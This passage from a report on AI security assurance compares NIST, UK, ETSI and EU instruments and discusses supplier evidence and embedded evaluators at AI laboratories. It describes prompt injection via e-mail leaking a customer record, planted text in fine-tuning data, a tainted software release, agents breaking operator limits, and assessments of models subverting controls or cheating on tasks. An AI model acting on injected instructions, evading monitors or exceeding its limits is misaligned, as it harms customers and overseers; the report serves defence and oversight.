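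NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the more detailed of the two. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. An overlay adapts some of these controls to a particular kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for five cases: using generative AI such as a language model, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI.

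NIST (2026) published an outline in January that shows what an entry would contain. Under "least privilege", the organisation works out the minimum access rights that users, services, models and data pipelines need for their tasks. The entry records whether the ordinary baseline already includes the control, at which stage of the system's life it applies, and which known attack it addresses. An assurance case needs to trace threats to controls, and the link to a known attack already provides part of that tracing. Other controls in the outline cover threat modelling, penetration testing and preventing data from leaving the system.

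NIST also handles conventional security better than prEN 18282 does. NIST assumes in its overlays that the organisation already has a specific published set of ordinary controls in place, and an auditor can check these line by line. The wording in prEN 18282, "conventional cybersecurity remains applicable", leaves the auditor to work out what it includes.

The overlays hardly exist yet. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026 in its January outline. On 20 October the project's page still offered only that outline, which covers predictive AI. The support company would need the volumes on generative AI and agents, and the agent volume is last in the planned order. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

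Work on agents has at least started. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a new index for agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST built its outline for predictive AI by matching controls to an earlier edition of this taxonomy, so it will presumably use the new edition to develop the agent overlay.

NIST's other project applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596), in December 2025. It divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

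The profile describes outcomes to aim for and lets each organisation choose its own controls. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* points out that this flexibility makes the profile usable by organisations with either new or mature security programmes. This flexibility also makes the profile hard to audit, because two companies could claim the same outcome based on very different designs.

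Both projects are voluntary for private companies, and nobody will inspect whether they follow the guidance. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs might come to use the profile to judge whether a company has been diligent. A company sued over a leaked record could then have to explain why it ignored advice that its competitors followed.

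In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate such agents, but the agencies say deployers may also find them useful. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI had not done this adequately when it restarted its cyber evaluations shortly before the Hugging Face breach.

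The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits without an instruction from the operator or an attacker. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition. If an injected e-mail causes the support assistant to leak a record, the leak doesn't count, because an attacker gave the instruction. A company that used this definition to decide what to report internally would need a separate rule for prompt injection.

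### The British code and international guidance

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code has 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of data and models, and it covers both the developers of AI and the organisations that operate it. The support company is both, since it wrote the application and runs it. The code calls for threat modelling, an inventory of assets, a record of system prompts, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it recommends independent testers. This is a good list of the evidence the support company's assurance case needs, but officials don't check whether a company has any of it.

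The code has had more influence through ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, which turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a proposed European Standard. Public consultation on ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) ran from 25 September to 24 November 2025, and ETSI published the final standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of the year. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the British code's implementation guide and helps to lead OWASP's work on agents, reports in *Agentic Security* (2026) that the guide is now part of the ETSI standard.

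The standard covers both models and systems. A buyer can require a supplier to meet it by writing it into their contract. But a European Standard does not automatically become a harmonised standard, and following this one does not give a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 27090 is a planned international standard on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft international standard in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC cited it in prEN 18282. It gives guidance instead of requirements, so an auditor could not certify a company against it, but it could help a team write its threat model and explain its choice of controls.

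In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agentic AI. It covers agents in use, so it is more relevant to the support assistant than most rules about models. It is only advice, and the agencies don't inspect the companies that receive it. Like NIST's profile, it may matter most after a breach, when a company has to explain why it ignored its own government's warning.

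### Documents without security

Sceptics of compliance reasonably fear that companies will respond to these requirements with documents instead of better designs. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article into yes-or-no checks, one of which is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider that spent an afternoon on easy tests could truthfully answer yes. When providers assess their own systems, they also have an interest in a favourable answer. Engineers complain about the same problem in safety cases, where they call it "paper safety", but here providers also face a legal deadline.

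Defenders of such rules can reply that a document creates a duty and a record, and that somebody can check both. Suppose a manager at the support company has to sign a statement that the assistant can open every customer's record and that the company accepts the risk. The signature itself does not make the assistant safer, but after a leak, an authority could use it to establish quickly that the company knew about the problem. A manager who expects this might ask for a narrower look-up tool before signing.

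Deadlines are especially easy to check. Cline left a security researcher's warning unanswered for 39 days, until the researcher published the flaw. A legal duty to handle such reports would not have revealed the shared cache, but the date on the researcher's e-mail would have been enough to prove a violation.

The reply works only if the record shows the decision that matters and somebody with authority reads it. Confirming that the provider has completed its test reports does not meet the first condition. Asking "Can the model choose whose record to open?" would reveal much more about the design, and the question takes no longer to answer. Voluntary guidance usually fails the second condition, unless a customer writes it into a contract or a court considers it. Article 15 could meet both conditions from December 2027, if the final standard includes precise questions about tools and permissions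 and national authorities have staff who can understand the answers.

### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026, or the latest known stage for drafts.

| Instrument | Binding? | Model or system | Evidence | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | System, though most listed attacks target the model | Technical documentation and test reports | Usually the provider; authorities can inspect | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
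| prEN 18282 | No; could support a presumption of compliance | System, AI-specific risks only | Threats, risks, measures and tests, linked to one another | The provider, or an assessor where the law requires one | Consultation closed in July 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for manufacturers | Product as sold | Vulnerability reports; later a risk assessment and documentation | Usually the manufacturer; authorities can inspect | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
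| GDPR | Yes, for personal data | Deployed system | Proof of appropriate security; breach notices | Data protection authorities | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Model | Evaluations, adversarial tests and incident reports | The AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| NIST control overlays | No, for private companies | System | Controls matched to attacks | The organisation or its auditor | Outline only; completion planned for 2027 |
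| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No | The organisation and its systems | Outcomes, with no fixed proof | The organisation | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Agents, mainly in training and evaluation | Incident records and notifications | Nobody | Published in October 2026 |
| UK code of practice | No | Both | Threat model, inventory, tests and monitoring | Nobody | Published in January 2025 |
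| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only through a contract | Both | Much as in the UK code | The buyer or an auditor | Final |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | System | None; guidance only | Nobody | Draft as of May 2026 |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | No | System | None that an outsider can demand | Nobody | Published in May 2026 |

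## Who supplies the evidence, and when does it expire?

Most official guidance leaves it to the support company to show that its assistant is secure, but the company doesn't hold all the evidence. The model's supplier has some of it and will share only part of that. Much of the rest describes an earlier version of the assistant, before somebody edited the prompt or added a tool.

### Hosted, downloaded and adapted models

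A company that rents a model stays accountable for what the finished system does. OWASP AI Exchange advises companies to turn every control they can't carry out themselves into a requirement on the supplier, and then verify the supplier's evidence.

If the support company instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, customer records would no longer go to a supplier, which would remove the weakest subclaim in its assurance case. The model would also stay the same until the company chose to replace it. But the company would have to show that its servers are patched and isolated, and that the model file is genuine. It could check that the file's hash matches the one the publisher lists. A match would show that nobody altered the file in transit, but not whether somebody had tampered with the training data earlier.

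Adapting a model can bypass these controls. Suppose the company trained the model further on five years of support e-mail to teach it the house style. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so Mrs Jones's address might now be in the weights, where the restriction on look-ups wouldn't protect it. The approval step wouldn't help, because the software holds replies for approval only after a look-up. Strangers also wrote much of that e-mail, and one of them could have planted text to influence the model. The company would have to keep customers' mail out of the training data or have an employee approve every reply.

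A single request can also pass through all three kinds of model. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a hosted general-purpose model, a classifier on the company's own machines and a specially adapted search model. The company would then need separate evidence for each model.

### What the owner can check

| Question about the support assistant | What the company can check itself | What it must take from the supplier |
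|---|---|---|
| Can the model open another customer's record? | The code, the permissions and scripted tests | Nothing |
| Does text from other conversations reach the model? | What its own software sends | That the supplier's servers keep requests apart |
| Which model wrote this reply? | The model name in the supplier's response | That the name still refers to the same weights, filters and settings |
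| What happens to the records it sends? | Which fields it sends | How long the supplier keeps them, who can read them and whether it trains on them |
| How often does the model call a scam genuine? | Its own tests, through the supplier's interface | Results from larger or more skilled tests |
| Has anyone tampered with the model? | Very little | How the supplier protects its training data and weights |

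The first question matters most to Mrs Jones, and the restricted design lets the company answer it without asking anyone. In the original design, the model chose whose record to open, so the answer would have depended on how the supplier had trained the model.

### How suppliers pass evidence on

A system card leaves open whether the customer receives the configuration that the supplier tested, and whether the tests resemble the customer's use.

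A contract can oblige the supplier to delete records after 30 days, report breaches and give notice before changing or retiring a model. Notice is especially valuable because it gives the company time to repeat its tests. But a contract proves only that the supplier made a promise. If the supplier breaks it, the company may get compensation, but that can't undo a leak of Mrs Jones's address.

Audit reports add an outsider's judgement. For a SOC 2 report, a common type, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls, often over six or twelve months. The provider chooses the scope, so the report may leave out a newly launched model service. The audit period may also have ended months before a customer reads the report. SOC 2 reports can also list controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate, such as limits on who holds the access keys. A customer who skips that list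 may never put those controls in place.

A signed build record, also called provenance, lets a customer check where a piece of software came from:

1. An automated build service fetches a particular version of the source code and compiles it.
2. The service writes a record that names the source version and the build instructions, and gives the hash of the finished file.
3. It signs the record with a key that the developers can't use themselves.
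4. The customer checks the signature, computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two hashes.

The intruder who published a tainted release of Cline used a stolen token and probably had no build record for it, so a customer who required one would have rejected the release. That check would not have caught an attack through Cline's other weakness, which let outsiders put tampered files into the cache that its release job loaded. The job would then have signed a genuine record for a compromised program.

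For a hosted model, the fourth step is impossible because the customer never receives the file. The supplier could sign each answer together with the name of the model that produced it, but the customer would still have to trust the supplier's servers to attach the right name. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software a server has loaded. This would be better evidence if the supplier offered it and published the expected measurement.

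An AI bill of materials is a list of a system's models, datasets and software libraries, with the version and supplier of each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for listing software, can also describe models and datasets. The list is most useful when someone announces a flaw. When Claude found the buffer overflow in libexpat, for instance, a company with a good list could have checked in minutes whether any of its programs used that library.

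A bill of materials doesn't show what the components are allowed to do. The support assistant's original and restricted designs could have identical bills, since both use the same model, mail software and database. A hosted model will also usually appear as a single line, because the supplier is unlikely to itemise its training data for customers.

### Changes that undermine earlier evidence

OWASP AI Exchange warns that a change to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and recommends versioning all of these together. One way to do this is to store each test result with a list of the components it depends on and a hash of each. When a component changes, the results that depend on it stop counting until somebody repeats the test or explains why the old result still holds.

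The five changes below affect different parts of the assurance case.

| Change | What stops counting | Test again | Argue again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results that depend on the model's behaviour | End-to-end attacks and ordinary customer questions, each several times | Every claim based on a success rate |
| Edited prompt | The same results | The same tests, starting with attacks that have worked before | Any claim that relied on the old wording |
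| New tool | The list of ways data can leave | Scripted requests to the tool, alone and combined with the others | The whole claim about records |
| Wider permission | The limit on what a hijacked model can reach | Scripted requests just inside and just outside the new limit | The impact of each threat, and who accepts it |
| New data source | The list of people whose text the model reads | Injections planted in that source | Whether the source contains records that no control covers |

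Even a one-sentence prompt edit is a reason to repeat the tests. Adding one policy to the prompt made GPT-5.6 Sol much safer in OpenAI's workplace tests, and a careless edit could presumably make it less safe. Adding a tool usually changes the prompt too, because the software describes the tool in the model's input.

Adding a data source can be the most harmful change and the hardest to notice. Suppose the company lets the assistant read past complaints, which contain names and addresses, to improve its answers. The model can now read these details without using the look-up tool, so the software sends the reply without waiting for an employee to approve it. The claim that no record leaves without approval is now false, even though the model, the look-up tool and the approval software have not changed.

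### Why enforced claims last longer

A change of model affects the company's two main claims very differently. The first is that the assistant rarely tells customers that a scam is genuine. The company expected about one false reassurance a year with a model that followed hidden instructions 2 per cent of the time. If the supplier switches to a model that follows them 6 per cent of the time, the company should expect about three a year, but it can't learn this from the old result.

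The second claim is that no record leaves without approval. None of its seven subclaims is about how the model behaves, so the evidence for it, including the scripted tests, remains valid after the switch.

There are two reservations. First, an employee still has to read each draft, and a new model might write more convincing drafts, so the company should repeat its test with planted wrong replies. Second, a much more capable model might find a flaw in the enforcement software. The assistant's model can't run code, but the software still parses whatever the model writes, so engineers should review the parser again if a new model is far better at finding such flaws.

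Suppliers don't always announce changes. The company could watch for them by sending a copy of the assistant the same 200 test scams every night and counting the wrong answers. At a failure rate of 2 per cent it would expect four. If it treats ten or more as an alarm, and the e-mails fail independently, then

P(10 or more failures | 2 per cent) ≈ 0.007, and P(10 or more failures | 6 per cent) ≈ 0.77.

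There would be two or three false alarms a year. If the failure rate tripled, the company would have about a 75 per cent chance of noticing on the first night. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent could go unnoticed for weeks.

Evidence also goes out of date when the system stays the same, because attackers learn new methods and researchers publish new flaws. A penetration test should therefore have an expiry date even if the code never changes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts security controls into 15 families and places 11 of them in all four phases of a system's life, from design to operation. Those 11 include supply-chain security, testing, and the signing and version control of models.

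### Assessors inside the laboratories

Customers can't inspect a supplier's training or internal tests, so they have had to rely on the supplier's own account of them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would let outside assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation in September with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings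 but can require redactions in set categories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much redactions can matter. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. In assurance-case terms, readers have a claim and a credible assessor's name, but can't check much of the argument supporting the claim. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which has little bearing on the security of a customer's mailbox.

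OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the agreed scopes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
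| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, evaluation and internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, probably, a test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
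| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks, unpaid; nothing published about internal-only models |

Critics consider this far less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise, since Transluce calls its own access "not comparable"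 to an employee's. But Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, which will help readers judge how much its findings cover.

### Who assesses customers' deployments?

None of these assessments covers the security architecture of a customer's product. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The work on monitoring by METR and Apollo Research comes closest, but it concerns the software around OpenAI's own agents. That software is well worth examining after the Hugging Face breach, though examining it won't show whether the support company lets its model open too many records.

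This division of labour is reasonable, because a team of six can't visit every company that rents a model, and nobody else can examine a laboratory's training runs. But a customer may read "independently assessed" in a supplier's brochure and wrongly assume that the assessment covers the customer's own product.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The paper is about AI laboratories, but its argument applies equally to the support company, which has no embedded assessor. In October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly warned that an evaluator who tests only the model inside an agent may miss the effect of the surrounding software, according to EconoTimes. The article adds that assessing a complete agent is still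 expensive.

In practice the support company will have to assess its own deployment or pay a penetration tester or an AISVS auditor to do it. A data protection authority might also examine the deployment, but probably only after a breach. Suppliers could make the work cheaper by testing a few typical designs, such as a mail assistant with a look-up tool, and publishing the complete configuration with the results. A customer would then need new tests and arguments only where its own deployment differs from the published design.

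Surveys that ask companies whether they test their agents can't establish how much testing gets done. A "yes" could mean anything from a superficial check to a thorough attack. The person who answers may not know about agents that other departments have set up, and companies that take security seriously are probably more willing to reply. Asking when each agent was last tested and last changed would be more informative.
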